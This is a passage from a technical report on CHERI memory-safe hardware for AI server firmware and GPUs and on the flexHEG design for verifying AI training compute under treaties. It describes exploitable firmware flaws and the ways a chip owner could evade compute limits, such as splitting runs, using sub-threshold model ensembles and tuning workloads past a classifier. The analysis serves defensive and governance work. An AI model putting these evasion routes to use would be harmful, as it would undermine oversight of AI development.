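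A port can also run correctly but leave gaps in its protection. SQLite's allocator keeps records next to each block of memory it hands out. To save work, Meignan--Masson and colleagues left each block's capability wide enough to cover those records, so a faulty program could still corrupt them. CheriBSD's kernel has a function that returns a capability for all physical memory, for drivers and other low-level code. Li and colleagues counted 401 uses of it, and developers had converted only 107 to a version restricted to a single page. The browser engine that Joly and Amar attacked had the same weakness. An inspector should look for this sort of shortcut in firmware, because firmware constantly accesses hardware registers at fixed addresses.

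By default, the compiler leaves some of these gaps open because it doesn't set bounds on individual fields of a record. Meignan--Masson and colleagues detected no loss of speed when they turned on these bounds in small tests. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025), a study of CHERI's use in defence, recommended that CHERI's developers remove potentially insecure defaults from the tools and document what users need to know.

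Companies that used the boards reported few problems. Digital Catapult's *Digital Security by Design programme case study* quotes CAN-PHANTOM, which tested whether CHERI catches the kind of stack overflow that lets attackers take control of a system. The company had expected more trouble, but found that "almost everything we tried just worked as advertised". It also thought that CHERI could expose bugs earlier in design and so reduce later firmware updates. Sensor IT found functions it had not expected and kept its board for further experiments. Digital Catapult helped to run the scheme and chose which comments to publish, so the comments are weak evidence about how a typical company would fare. University of Oxford's *Oxford e-Research Centre project shows the way to a secure digital future*, on a project with the security company CyberHive, claims that software flaws in memory access become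 impossible to exploit, but Joly and Amar's attacks contradict this.

### Rust

Rust is a programming language whose compiler rejects most programs that could misuse memory. Li and colleagues compared it with CHERI on 234 vulnerabilities in Linux device drivers, which an earlier study had examined for Rust. Rust would have prevented 198 of them (84%). CHERI would have blocked 166 (about 70%) with revocation and 89 (38%) without it.

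Much of Rust's lead over CHERI comes from mistakes in how long an object stays in memory and from uninitialised memory. Rust and CHERI do equally well on bugs caused by unchecked outside input, at 39 of 44 cases each. If the driver bugs are a fair guide, a message parser on a management chip would therefore gain about as much from CHERI as from a rewrite in Rust.

The Rust compiler finds many mistakes before a program ships, whereas CHERI stops the program when a mistake occurs. Microsoft thinks shutting down the affected component is probably the only safe response in C, because error-recovery code has been a source of vulnerabilities. Rust can also insert checks that stop a program when a number exceeds its range, which would catch the 32-bit counter that returns to zero at 4.3 billion, but developers often switch these checks off in finished products. CHERI would catch the overflow only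 if the program then used the wrong number to access memory out of bounds.

CHERI's advantage is that it can protect large amounts of old code. Rewriting a database or a kernel of several million lines is usually too expensive, while the ports described above took a few people months or less. The difference in effort is smaller for firmware, which has much less code. CHERI also limits the damage from mistakes in "unsafe" Rust, where programmers turn off the compiler's checks, as low-level code often requires. Li and colleagues point out that such a mistake can expose the whole memory, whereas on a CHERI processor the faulty code could reach only the memory its capabilities cover. Developers can use both, since UKRI lists Rust among the languages that work with CHERI.

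### Memory tagging

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension labels every 16 bytes of memory with one of 16 tags and puts a matching tag in the unused upper bits of each pointer. When a program uses a pointer, the processor compares the two tags and reports an error if they differ. The allocator changes the tag when it releases memory, so an old pointer usually stops working.

Tagging is much easier to adopt than CHERI. Pointers keep their size and existing libraries still work. Meignan--Masson and colleagues ported all six database systems, and in most of them changed only the code that manages memory. Average slowdowns were roughly 5–10% or less in most cases. Tagging slowed LadyBugDB more than CHERI did, because the program allocates many blocks of memory and each new one needs tagging. Commercial chips already have the feature, and phone makers have led its adoption. Android is the only system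 whose tools extend tagging from the heap to the stack and global variables.

Tagging depends partly on chance. With 16 tags, a wrong pointer matches by accident one time in 16, or 6.25%, which the paper on MallocSan gives as the rate of errors that tagging unavoidably misses. In tests by Meignan--Masson and colleagues, tagging caught 89% of accesses outside an object's bounds and 88% of use-after-free errors, somewhat less than that rate implies. An allocator can guarantee that neighbouring blocks have different tags, which catches the common overflow that runs straight from one block into the next. Tagging cannot separate fields within one object.

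For an ordinary phone, a 94% chance of catching an attack is valuable, since a failed attempt crashes the program and may alert the maker. An AI chip's owner can restart the chip and try again, and any crashes happen in his own building. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1/16, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (15/16)^n,

which is 72% after 20 attempts and 96% after 50. He may not need to guess, because, as Microsoft notes, an attacker who reads an existing pointer learns its tag and can then make pointers that the processor accepts. CHERI has no such secret, so repeating an attack does not improve its chances. On Morello Linux, though, which lacks revocation, tagging did better than CHERI against use-after-free errors.

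### From operating systems to AI firmware

The studies cover Microsoft's products, a desktop, two kernels, several databases and a Python interpreter, but not the firmware of an AI server. The nearest evidence is probably the set of Linux driver bugs, because drivers, like management firmware, exchange messages with devices and control hardware. Use-after-free errors may be rarer in firmware, and revocation less important, because many small controllers allocate all their memory at the start and never release it. But firmware may be harder to protect because it needs broad access to hardware registers, and an attacker could exploit any capability that covers too much.

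A more direct test would be to port the firmware of a real server controller to CHERIoT, reintroduce its known vulnerabilities, and give skilled attackers several months with it. That would measure bugs, speed and code changes together on the kind of software that matters for the first of the five conditions, which is that nobody can hijack the firmware.

Even good results on past bugs would probably overstate the protection against future attacks. The vulnerability lists record the bugs people looked for and found when corrupting memory was an easy way into a system. Once CHERI closes that route, attackers have more reason to look for confused object types, missing permission checks and capabilities with loose bounds. Joly and Amar, who were working as defenders, looked for such bugs within about a year of starting work on CHERI.

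## CHERI prototypes for accelerators, GPUs and trusted execution

Linux driver bugs are the nearest substitute for a record of bugs in AI firmware, but AI servers differ from ordinary computers. Many of their processors run their own firmware, and their accelerators can read and write memory without going through the main processor. Several British-funded projects have tried to extend CHERI to these parts.

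### Firmware in an AI server

Firmware runs in at least four places in such a machine:

- Each GPU contains the small management processors that start and control it. In recent NVIDIA GPUs, one of them also does work that the driver on the main processor used to do.
- The host processor, which feeds work to the GPUs, runs start-up firmware before it loads the operating system and the GPU driver.
- The board controller is a separate small computer on the main board. Administrators use it to restart the server, watch temperatures and install firmware over a network, even when the host is off. It often runs a small version of Linux.
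- The network card runs firmware that moves data between servers. Some cards have several processors and a full operating system.

In *CAPcelerate* (2022), Markettos, Metzger and colleagues called the software around accelerators, from applications down to firmware, "poorly defended from compromise". Two flaws in board controllers illustrate the problem, though only one was a memory-safety bug.

In 2024 Supermicro, a large maker of AI servers, fixed a flaw, CVE-2024-36435. Anyone who could reach the controller's login page could send it data that overflowed a buffer on the stack, and might then run their own code on the controller without a password. This is the same mistake as in the 80-byte message example. A CHERI processor would have stopped the write at the end of the buffer if the firmware had set the bounds correctly.

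In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in board-controller firmware that AMI sells to many server makers. Eclypsium confirmed it on servers including HPE's Cray XD670, which has eight GPUs. An attacker could forge a header in a web request to skip the controller's login, then install malicious firmware or disable the machine. In June 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA added the vulnerability to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The attack involved no out-of-bounds memory access, so CHERI would not have helped.

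GPU makers keep most of the firmware inside their chips closed, so outsiders know less about its bugs. Hijacking a board controller does not necessarily give an attacker control of the GPU, because the GPU's secure boot should still reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. But an attacker who controls the board controller's firmware is well placed to look for a bug in the GPU's firmware.

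### Memory that the main processor does not guard

On a CHERI host processor, every read and write by a program goes through a capability, but an ordinary accelerator's do not. To start a job, the driver writes the addresses of the input and output buffers into the accelerator's control registers. The accelerator then accesses the buffers itself, using direct memory access (DMA). Because it uses plain addresses, a faulty or malicious job can read or write memory outside those buffers.

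*Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Cheng, Markettos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a malicious job on a shared video decoder could copy somebody else's confidential video call. The job could also overwrite a capability that a program on the main processor had stored in memory and give it wider bounds, which would undermine CHERI on the main processor too. Morello prevents this forgery because its accelerators cannot write valid capabilities, but that does not protect ordinary data.

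Larger computers restrict DMA with an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which allows or forbids access to whole pages of memory, usually 4,096 bytes each. For example, a running total of operations might be stored at address 24,576, and the driver might give a job a 2,000-byte buffer starting at 24,640. Both are in the page from 24,576 to 28,671. The IOMMU has to allow access to the whole page, so a job that starts writing 64 bytes before its buffer overwrites the total. A capability for the buffer would cover only addresses 24,640 to 26,639, and a check against it would block the write. Drivers can avoid the problem by giving every buffer its own pages, but this uses more memory and they have to do it every time.

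### Checking capabilities at the accelerator's memory interface

DSbD paid £1.2 million for CAPcelerate, a Cambridge project led by Timothy Jones and Theo Markettos. CTSRD-CHERI's *CAPcelerate Project* describes work on capabilities for GPUs, FPGAs, AI and cryptographic accelerators, and the software that drives them. The team considered both adding capabilities to accelerators and guarding against malicious accelerators.

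Jones and Markettos are also among the designers of the CapChecker, the device that Cheng and colleagues propose. It sits between an unmodified accelerator and memory, and works like this:

1. A program on the CHERI main processor asks for a job to run, and the driver allocates a buffer for each input and output. Each buffer comes with a capability.
2. The driver sends these capabilities to the CapChecker over a connection that the accelerator cannot use. The CapChecker checks their tags and stores them in a table, next to a number for the job and a number for the buffer.
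3. When the accelerator asks to read or write memory, the CapChecker works out which job and buffer the request belongs to and looks up the capability.
4. If the address lies within the bounds and the permissions allow the access, the request goes through. If not, the CapChecker blocks it and records an error that the main processor can read.
5. Every write by the accelerator clears the tag of the memory it touches, so no job can alter a capability and leave it valid.
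6. When the job ends, the driver removes its capabilities from the table.

Working out which buffer a memory request belongs to can be difficult. An accelerator that multiplies two matrices, C = A × B, may have a separate memory connection for each matrix, in which case the connection identifies the buffer. If all three share one connection, the driver puts a buffer number in the top 8 bits of each address, leaving 56 bits for the address. A program that can manipulate addresses inside the accelerator can change those 8 bits and reach B when it should be reading A, but it still cannot reach another job's memory.

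Cheng and colleagues built the CapChecker on an FPGA with 19 benchmark accelerators, using eight copies of each. It slowed them by 1.4% on average and by less than 5% in most cases, though one very short job took 30% longer (5,020 clock cycles instead of 3,863). With room for 256 capabilities, the CapChecker added about 15% to the circuit's area. Its size depends on the number of buffers, not the size of the accelerator, so the share would be much smaller on a large chip. For a matrix of 40 million bytes, the CapChecker needs one entry, while an IOMMU with 4,096-byte pages needs about 9,800. An IOMMU with larger pages would need fewer.

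The security evidence is weaker than the speed measurements. Cheng and colleagues reasoned through a standard list of memory weaknesses to judge which ones the design would block, but did not have anyone try to attack it. They did find that particular test data caused buffer overflows in most of the benchmark accelerators, so the mistakes that the CapChecker guards against occur in ordinary accelerator code.

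The CapChecker assumes that the accelerator does not allocate memory while it runs, which excludes GPUs and Google's TPUs, the chips that do most AI work. Cheng and colleagues think the design suits other AI hardware, such as Cerebras's chips, whose many cores rely on a main processor to set up their buffers. By itself, the CapChecker also does not protect memory that the driver has released too early. *Towards Heterogeneous CHERI Compartmentalization* (Cheng, April 2026) still listed dynamic memory management as future work.

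The design also depends on a trustworthy operating system and driver. That is reasonable for a cloud company worried about a malicious customer, but in the treaty example the owner controls both. The owner could load a capability for the running total into the table, and the CapChecker, working as designed, would let the accelerator overwrite the total. To prevent this, a controller that the owner cannot reprogram would have to fill the table.

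In *All-Caps!*, Stark, Markettos and Moore (2026) address the table's fixed size. CHERI's tags work only if every device that handles a capability respects them, while a table works with untrusted devices but can fill up. They propose replacing the tag with a cryptographic code computed with a secret key. An untrusted device can store the capability and pass it on, but the check fails if the device changes it. The system keeps a short list of keys and deletes a key to cancel every capability made with it. Stark and colleagues report that the scheme works with a full operating system and reaches maximum throughput. Unlike CHERI's tags, however, the scheme relies on secrets, so an owner who could extract the keys from the chip could make any capability.

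### A GPU with capabilities inside

A checker outside the chip does not suit a GPU because it could not identify which buffer each of the GPU's many requests belonged to, and accesses to the fast memory inside the chip would never reach it. The other option is to build capabilities into the GPU's own cores. The Cambridge team described this approach in Naylor, Joannou and colleagues (2025), *CHERI-SIMT report*, and then in a conference paper, Naylor, Joannou and colleagues (2026), *CHERI-SIMT*.

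GPU programs have the same kinds of bug as other C and C++ programs. Naylor and colleagues show a five-line program in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs, that prints a secret value by reading one place past the variable it should read. They cite a survey that found 13 buffer overflows in 175 GPU benchmark programs, and attacks in which other researchers used such overflows to run their own code on a GPU. The harm can spread to the program on the main processor that started the GPU code, because newer tools let GPU code use that program's memory.

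Adding CHERI to a GPU looked impractical because of the extra register storage it would need. A GPU runs threads in groups, typically of 32, that execute the same instruction at the same time on different data. Each thread has its own registers, and a large GPU has hundreds of thousands of threads. Capabilities would roughly double the width of every register, and so roughly double the register storage, which already takes up a large part of the chip.

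Naylor and colleagues avoid most of this overhead by having the hardware store bounds and permissions once for the whole group of 32 threads, and separately only when they differ. The threads usually work on different elements of the same array, so their addresses differ but their bounds and permissions are identical. With this compression, register storage grew by 14% instead of 103%. The 7% in the paper's abstract is a forecast that assumes a better compiler.

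The other saving is in the circuits for capability instructions. Programs check bounds constantly but rarely set them, and setting bounds takes about ten times as much logic as checking them. The designers therefore gave each of the 32 lanes its own checking circuit and had all the lanes share one circuit for setting bounds. The results for one core on an FPGA were as follows.

| | No CHERI | CHERI without savings | CHERI with savings |
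|---|---|---|---|
| Logic blocks | 126,753 | 166,796 (+32%) | 149,356 (+18%) |
| On-chip memory, kilobits | 2,156 | 4,399 (+104%) | 2,394 (+11%) |
| Clock, MHz | 180 | 181 | 180 |

The savings reduce the extra logic by 44%, from 40,043 blocks to 22,603. This is the "44%" in the abstract, which is easily mistaken for the size of the extra logic, 18%. Across 14 benchmark programs, CHERI increased running time by 1.6% on average, and none of the programs needed source code changes. This is far less than the slowdowns on Morello. Naylor and colleagues explain that GPU programs load and store few capabilities, because they seldom follow chains of pointers and their compilers remove most function calls.

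Rust versions of the benchmarks ran 46% slower than the C++ versions on the same GPU. Software bounds checks alone accounted for 34%. On a CPU, the Rust compiler can often prove a check unnecessary and remove it, but in GPU code it can rarely relate a thread's number to the length of an array. The case for hardware checking is therefore stronger for the GPU's own programs than for firmware.

The prototype is much smaller than a data-centre GPU. It has one core with 2,048 threads, while NVIDIA's GA100, from 2020, has 128 cores and more than 250,000 threads, and later chips are larger. The prototype has no caches and uses 32-bit addresses, whereas a data-centre GPU needs 64-bit ones. Naylor and colleagues expect the relative overhead to be lower in a commercial GPU, which has many other circuits that CHERI does not change. This is plausible, since it happened when Arm added CHERI to a full-featured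 server core, but the effect of 128 cores competing for memory remains a projection. Their tests cover only out-of-bounds accesses, not the use of memory after its release.

NVIDIA researchers have worked on the same problem without CHERI. *GPUArmor* (2026) combines compiler analysis with a little extra hardware to catch both kinds of error, at an average slowdown of 8%. A variant that does not require recompiling programs slows them by 2.2%. These figures come from different workloads and a different design, so they are not directly comparable with Cambridge's 1.6%. They suggest that GPU makers that want memory safety have alternatives to CHERI.

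Neither approach protects the firmware, which runs on the management processors rather than the cores that do the arithmetic. A safer GPU core would still help against a remote attacker by removing one way to use a malicious model file to take control of a GPU program and then attack the firmware.

### The GPU driver and an edge AI grant

Attackers can also reach the firmware through the driver on the host, which sends commands to the management processors. The driver usually runs in the operating system's kernel, where one bug can expose the whole machine. CAPcelerate moved the low-level part of a GPU driver out of the kernel and, in February 2023, tested it on Morello with recordings of computer games.

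*Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments* (Metzger, Markettos and colleagues, 2025) reports that running the driver as an ordinary separate process slowed computing jobs by 7.9% on average and graphics by 5.5%. With a CHERI compartment instead, the averages were 6% and 5%, and the slowdown in the worst computing job fell from 48% to 37%. CHERI's advantage is modest, and most of the security benefit comes from moving the driver out of the kernel, which needs no new hardware. An owner who wants false reports can install a different driver, so the chip's firmware has to treat every command from the host as hostile anyway.

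DSbD also paid for one small attempt to run AI software on Morello. Innovate UK's *Results of Competition* (2021) lists £77,706 for the company Oxon.Tech to work on "Porting Edge AI Workflows to CHERI/Morello". Edge AI runs on a device in the field, in this case a tracker that firefighters wear, which has its own chip for neural networks. The company planned to move as much of its software as possible to a simulated Morello and to look for ways of connecting the neural chip, through a USB port or by emulating it. This describes only the plan, so it is not evidence that the port succeeded. Even a complete port would have applied capabilities only to the software on the main processor, not to the neural chip.

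### Capabilities and trusted execution

A trusted execution environment is harder to secure than a compartment because it must be protected even from the operating system, which gives programs their capabilities on a CHERI machine. A malicious operating system could keep a capability for a program's memory and use it to read that memory at any time.

Yu, Watt and colleagues, from Singapore and Cambridge, argue that designs like CHERI provide bounds but do not extend to other kinds of isolation that secure software may need. Their design, Capstone, changes the capabilities themselves and is meant to support several kinds of isolation without any trusted software. The alternative is to keep CHERI and add a small trusted component that hands out memory and then gives up its own access.

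The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded the DSbD project on trusted execution, described in the University of Birmingham's *CAP-TEE*, from August 2020 to February 2025. One of its results, *CHERI-TrEE* (2023), combines capabilities with enclaves, which are protected areas that a program can create while the machine is running. The capabilities confine bugs in the program inside an enclave, which the enclave alone cannot do. The enclave keeps out the operating system, which would have to be trustworthy if capabilities were used alone.

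*CHERI-Crypt* (Jackson, Jiang and Oswald, 2025) addresses attackers who tap the wires between processor and memory by adding an encryption engine to a small 32-bit CHERI processor. When a program seals a capability, the engine encrypts the memory behind it, and only code that enters through the proper sealed call works with the decrypted data. Running a test enclave took 626 extra clock cycles, or about 6 microseconds at 100 MHz, when the engine handled 32 bytes at a time. The design needed roughly 3.5 times as much FPGA logic as the original processor, which is a heavy overhead for a cheap sensor but not for one controller on an AI accelerator.

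This kind of encryption also partly addresses the concern that an owner could change tags or bounds from outside the processor. But encryption alone does not necessarily detect changes to data, and physical attacks have defeated even commercial systems with encrypted memory.

DSbD also gave £79,550 to Verifoxx, a small identity-verification company, to divide the program inside a trusted execution environment into CHERI compartments. *Object Capability Model for Tee*, by the company's Subramanyan, describes the resulting framework as an environment for building prototypes.

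### Roots of trust with CHERI in 2026

Two open-source designs come closer to what an AI server could use. Finney reports in *The leading Root-of-Trust now integrates CHERI security technology* that Earl Grey 2, the next version of the OpenTitan root of trust, will use the CHERIoT version of the Ibex processor and add signatures and encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Symphony, an abandoned plan, would have paired OpenTitan with a CHERIoT processor. Earl Grey 2 revives that idea in a simpler form by building CHERI into the root of trust itself.

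CHERI-Mocha is a larger design for a secure enclave, a separate subsystem within a chip that runs sensitive code and guards keys. According to lowRISC (2025), the project behind it, COSMIC, aims for commercial quality and includes formal verification. lowRISC leads the project with Capabilities Limited, and DSIT and Innovate UK fund it until March 2028. lowRISC's *CHERI-Mocha Secure Enclave* describes a 64-bit processor that can run Linux, together with security components from OpenTitan. Two copies of the processor will run the same instructions in step, so if someone disturbs one of them, for example with a dip in voltage, their results should differ and the chip can react.

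lowRISC published a first version of the CHERI Mocha design on 26 March 2026 (*CHERI Mocha memory safe compute subsystem is now open*, 2026). According to lowRISC's *A Linux-capable secure enclave chip design with CHERI*, a second release boots a CHERI version of Linux on an FPGA and has all the hardware blocks an enclave needs.

In an AI server, CHERIoT suits the small controllers inside a GPU, which run a fixed program in a few hundred kilobytes of memory. A board controller that runs Linux needs a processor like CHERI-Mocha. Neither project is designing a controller specifically for an accelerator.

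The sources for this report contain no public evidence of an AI-chip maker using CHERI in its firmware controllers. Cheng and colleagues wrote in 2025 that modern accelerators with native CHERI support "do not yet exist", but they were describing the accelerators' own cores, and a company could be privately testing a CHERI controller alongside them. Suitable parts have only just begun to appear. CHERIoT (2025) reported in November that the first ICENI microcontrollers, made by the company SCI with the CHERIoT-Ibex core, were on their way back from the factory.

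### What CHERI adds to attestation

Basic attestation covers the firmware only as it was when the chip loaded it, so it does not reveal a later hijack. CHERI makes hijacks harder and keeps the signing key in its own compartment. An inspector who finds that the firmware's hash matches an approved version therefore has some reason to believe that the same code is still in control.

The hash has to cover both the counting program and the rules on which compartments may call which functions. On CHERIoT, a hash of the complete firmware image covers both. If the hash covered only the counting program, the owner could leave that program unchanged and give another compartment access to its total.

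CHERI does not help a remote inspector verify that a report came from a real CHERI processor. The owner could run the approved firmware in an emulator, a program that imitates a CHERI chip on an ordinary computer. Every capability check would still work, but the owner could pause the emulator, change the total in its memory and let it continue. The only difference the inspector could detect remotely is that the emulator lacks a private key certified by the manufacturer. The inspector's confidence that a real CHERI processor produced the report therefore depends entirely on the key and on the manufacturer's honesty in certifying it.

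Attestation is also difficult in an AI server because several processors can affect the result. A correct attestation from the GPU does not cover the network card or the board controller. UKRI's *SIPP*, a project led by Queen's University Belfast for small connected devices, has looked at attestation for a whole circuit board, which requires combining the chips' reports into a statement about the machine. For an accelerator, a simpler approach is to design the GPU so that it trusts no other device on the board. A hijacked board controller could then switch the GPU off or delay its reports but could not change them. The GPU's firmware would need its own protected processor, its own key and a count that no other device can write to.

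## The ARIA-commissioned design for guarantees on AI chips

ARIA commissioned flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a design for AI chips whose core is a protected processor with its own key and its own count. David Dalrymple came up with the original concept. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) set out a first version in August 2024, and a three-part study followed in April 2025. The treaty example comes from the study's overview, by Petrie and colleagues. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares ways of adding the mechanism to accelerators. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines how rival states could come to trust it.

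This design study describes components, sketches protocols and estimates effort, but contains no finished circuit or tested enclosure. Its four authors were confident in both years that some version would work, though in 2024 they were unsure how secure it could be.

The goal also became more modest between the two reports. Dalrymple had imagined bug-free chips that would enforce an agreed set of rules by themselves, without ever reporting to anyone. Petrie and colleagues now think early versions cannot do this, because a chip cannot observe its user's intentions and nobody should trust a new enclosure without occasional inspections. Those inspections require a register of who owns each chip and where it is. The 2025 design therefore also covers chips that only prove what they have done and leave enforcement to governments.

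### The guarantee processor and the secure enclosure

The guarantee processor is a small open-source computer that monitors one accelerator or a group of them. It checks whether the work meets a rule and signs a short statement of the result, so the details never leave the machine. Petrie and Aarne favour putting it on the only data path into and out of the accelerator, where it can log, encrypt or block traffic without relying on data reported by the accelerator.

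The processor can monitor more if it is closer to the chip, but it then has more data to handle. On NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, about 3,000 gigabytes a second move between the chip and its memory, 900 between neighbouring accelerators and 128 to the rest of the server. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these flows would take about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's computing power. They prefer to start with the network card, which other companies can make and data centres can replace. In NVIDIA's newer racks, however, 72 accelerators exchange data over faster links that bypass the network cards, so a processor on the card could monitor what enters and leaves the rack but not what the 72 chips send one another.

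The secure enclosure is a physical barrier around the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. If the aim is only to prove what a chip has done, the enclosure just needs to show signs of tampering, provided inspectors visit. To enforce a rule about future use, it must respond to tampering by destroying the chip as well as wiping its keys, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught could otherwise cut out the guarantee processor and keep an unrestricted accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest a conductive mesh in the walls, whose electrical properties change when someone drills through it, and a battery to keep the sensors working when the power is off. To disable the chip, the enclosure could discharge capacitors into it, permanently alter thousands of tiny switches in its circuits, or ignite a reactive material on its surface.

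Heat and breakdowns make such a box hard to build. A modern accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through a wall meant to keep out probes. Accelerators also fail often. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 chips, stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected stops. An enclosure that nobody may open would need spare accelerators inside it.

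### A licence for a large training run

Suppose five governments agree that any training run above 10^26 operations needs a licence signed by at least three of them. Combining the overview's account of licences with the technical part's method of counting, the rule would work like this:

1. The developer declares which devices will exchange data. Their guarantee processors look up one another's public keys and set up encrypted links, so a device outside the group cannot read the traffic.
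2. The developer switches each accelerator off and on to clear its memory. Each guarantee processor starts a log with a new identity for itself and a count of zero.
3. As an accelerator works, its guarantee processor adds the operations to its own entry. Whenever it sends data to another accelerator, it sends the whole log in front of the data.
4. The receiving processor adds any sources that are missing from its own log. Where both logs list a source, it keeps the higher count.
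5. If the next piece of work would take the sum of the log above 10^26, the processor looks for a licence. It checks the signatures and the expiry date, and blocks the work if either check fails.

If L_a(s) is the count that processor a holds for source s, then on receiving data from processor b it sets

L_a(s) = max(L_a(s), L_b(s)) for every s,

and its total is Σ_s L_a(s).

The log needs a separate entry for each source to avoid counting work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add this to its own 2,000, making 5,000. With separate entries, A's log holds 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct 3,000. If two logs have different counts for the same source, taking the higher one is safe because a source's count only rises.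 An entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log covering a million accelerators is about 30 megabytes.

The governments could deliver the licence as a file, so the data centre needs no internet connection. Licences have to expire because an owner can block any stop signal but gains nothing by blocking a renewal. The guarantee processor therefore needs a clock that the owner cannot slow down. If it counted the chip's working cycles instead, an owner could leave chips idle and save the licensed time for later.

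### Whether the count shows what was trained

The last of the five conditions is that the measurement supports the claim. The method above assumes that each guarantee processor has a count of the operations its own accelerator has performed. Petrie and Aarne propose getting this count by reading the accelerator's built-in counters, analysing the programs sent to it, or estimating from its power use. The counters can be trusted only as far as the chip that contains them, and power use gives only a rough estimate.

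For a chip that nobody trusts, the owner would declare each operation and the guarantee processor would recompute a random sample. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match one of the 192 computing units in NVIDIA's Blackwell chip, so that it could recheck about 0.5% of the work. If an owner falsified 1,000 operations and the processor sampled each with a probability of 1/192, the chance of catching at least one would be

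1 − (191/192)^1000 ≈ 99.5%.

Recomputing a declared operation can show that the owner misreported it, but cannot reveal work the owner never declared. To detect undeclared work, Petrie and colleagues suggest comparing the declared work with what the chips could have done. If a data centre can perform 10^26 operations in a month and its signed records cover 8 × 10^25, the owner has to explain the remaining fifth, for example with proof that the chips were idle.

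An owner could also split a run in two by loading the half-trained model into the second run as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest two defences. An auditor could inspect samples of the incoming data and sign its hash to certify that people produced it, though this becomes harder as developers train on more text written by other models. Alternatively, the guarantee processor could accept large files only if someone had recorded their hash months earlier. They calculate that with a limit of 10^26 operations and a delay of three months, reaching 10^27 in stages would take at least 30 months. Users' questions to a model cannot be delayed for three months, so the processor would admit small amounts of unexplained data and keep a tally.

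The rule is also vulnerable to systems made of several models. A developer could train ten networks, each below the limit and for a different kind of question, and send each question to the right one. Because the networks barely communicate, the guarantee processors would not add their counts together. Outside the monitored chips, a developer could also merge trained models or train them further. Petrie and colleagues judge, without experimental evidence, that such tricks are unlikely to gain more than a tenfold increase in computing power would, and they recommend setting limits low enough to allow for this.

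A count is not enough to establish more detailed claims, such as whether a run used reinforcement learning (training by reward). For that, the processors would have to record which operations acted on which data. At about 10 kilobytes a second for each accelerator, 100,000 accelerators would produce a gigabyte of records every second, so the processors would have to summarise the records as they went. Petrie and Aarne consider this the most valuable research problem in the design and say it needs significant work. The alternative is to classify workloads by their general pattern, but an owner who can test the classifier could alter a forbidden workload until it passed.

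Even a perfect count of operations is only a proxy for what a model can do, because better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations. Aarne and Petrie reply that those algorithms help the largest developers too, so a limit that the parties keep renegotiating can still cover the leading models. Their reply is persuasive if the aim is to stop one state from racing ahead, but weaker if the worry is a particular dangerous ability, which takes fewer operations to achieve every year. The mechanism could best support a claim that a declared model used no more than a stated number of operations.

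### Four ways to add it to a chip

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding the mechanism, which differ mainly in how much of the hardware has to change.

| Option | Time | Who has to help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in a trusted execution environment on the server | Soonest | Nobody beyond the data centre | Can prove use but not restrict it; weak against an owner with full physical access |
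| New firmware on existing chips | 2–4 years if integration is easy | The maker of the component, who must sign the firmware | A well-timed dip in voltage can defeat the signature check |
| Parts retrofitted to existing accelerators | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Data centres, and probably chip makers | Easier to detach; the owner may be able to falsify the data the parts read |
| Guarantee processor built into the accelerator | 3.7–7.9 years | The accelerator's designer | Outsiders find it harder to audit |

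The last estimate adds one to four years of design work to the 2.7 to 3.9 years that a new generation of chips takes to replace the old one in leading AI development. A manufacturer that began in October 2026 would complete that transition between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted deployment by 2027, before companies finished the largest data centres. Full integration could not have met that date even if work had started when they published.

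The paper sets cost targets instead of estimating a price per chip. An owner might accept 1–2% on top of the normal cost, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong political backing. A third party could develop the retrofit version for $10–100 million. The paper's estimates for that version's four parts (enclosure, processor, record of operations, and automatic checks) add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of joining them together, compared with about 120 for CHERI.

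Parts of the software option already existed when they wrote. NVIDIA had an early version of confidential computing for its GPUs, which covered a single server, and did not claim that it resisted sophisticated physical tampering. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were using such features to produce signed records of how a developer trained a model. The interim report by Petrie and colleagues mentions a proof of concept for flexHEG hardware, then being built from ordinary parts at under $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. Its builders did not intend it to meet the full security requirements. Petrie and Aarne also refer to a prototype that measures an accelerator's power draw in fine detail. Neither is close to being a sealed accelerator that can block computations.

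### Trusting a chip that a rival made

A treaty partner may have designed the guarantee processor, manufactured it, or both. Aarne and Petrie consider an existing commercial design the quickest basis for a standard, but its makers worked to commercial deadlines and designed it to resist weaker attackers. Open designs such as OpenTitan would be better. Publishing a design may still not prove it secure, since a designer can hide a weakness in a choice that looks innocent. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, did this to two encryption standards.

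They think the most suspicious states would insist on a new joint design in which each side justifies every choice to the other. This matters most for the enclosure, because physical protection is a less developed science than cryptography and formal proofs are less useful there. States that can't work together could duplicate the parts, with each bloc supplying a guarantee processor and an enclosure. The accelerator would run only when both processors gave the same output, and it would sit inside both enclosures, one nested in the other. A cheaper arrangement is for each bloc to build the enclosures for the other's chips, which gives it a strong incentive to make them secure. The same swap would not work for the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw in its licensing code could let one bloc switch off the other's chips.

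Even a trusted design leaves the factory to worry about. Aarne and Petrie propose permanent observers, tests by somebody other than the manufacturer, and random allocation of chips to customers, so that a cheat could not count on receiving the altered ones. Inspectors would also take apart about one device in a thousand. If a factory slips in n altered chips, the chance that at least one ends up in the sample is

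1 − 0.999^n,

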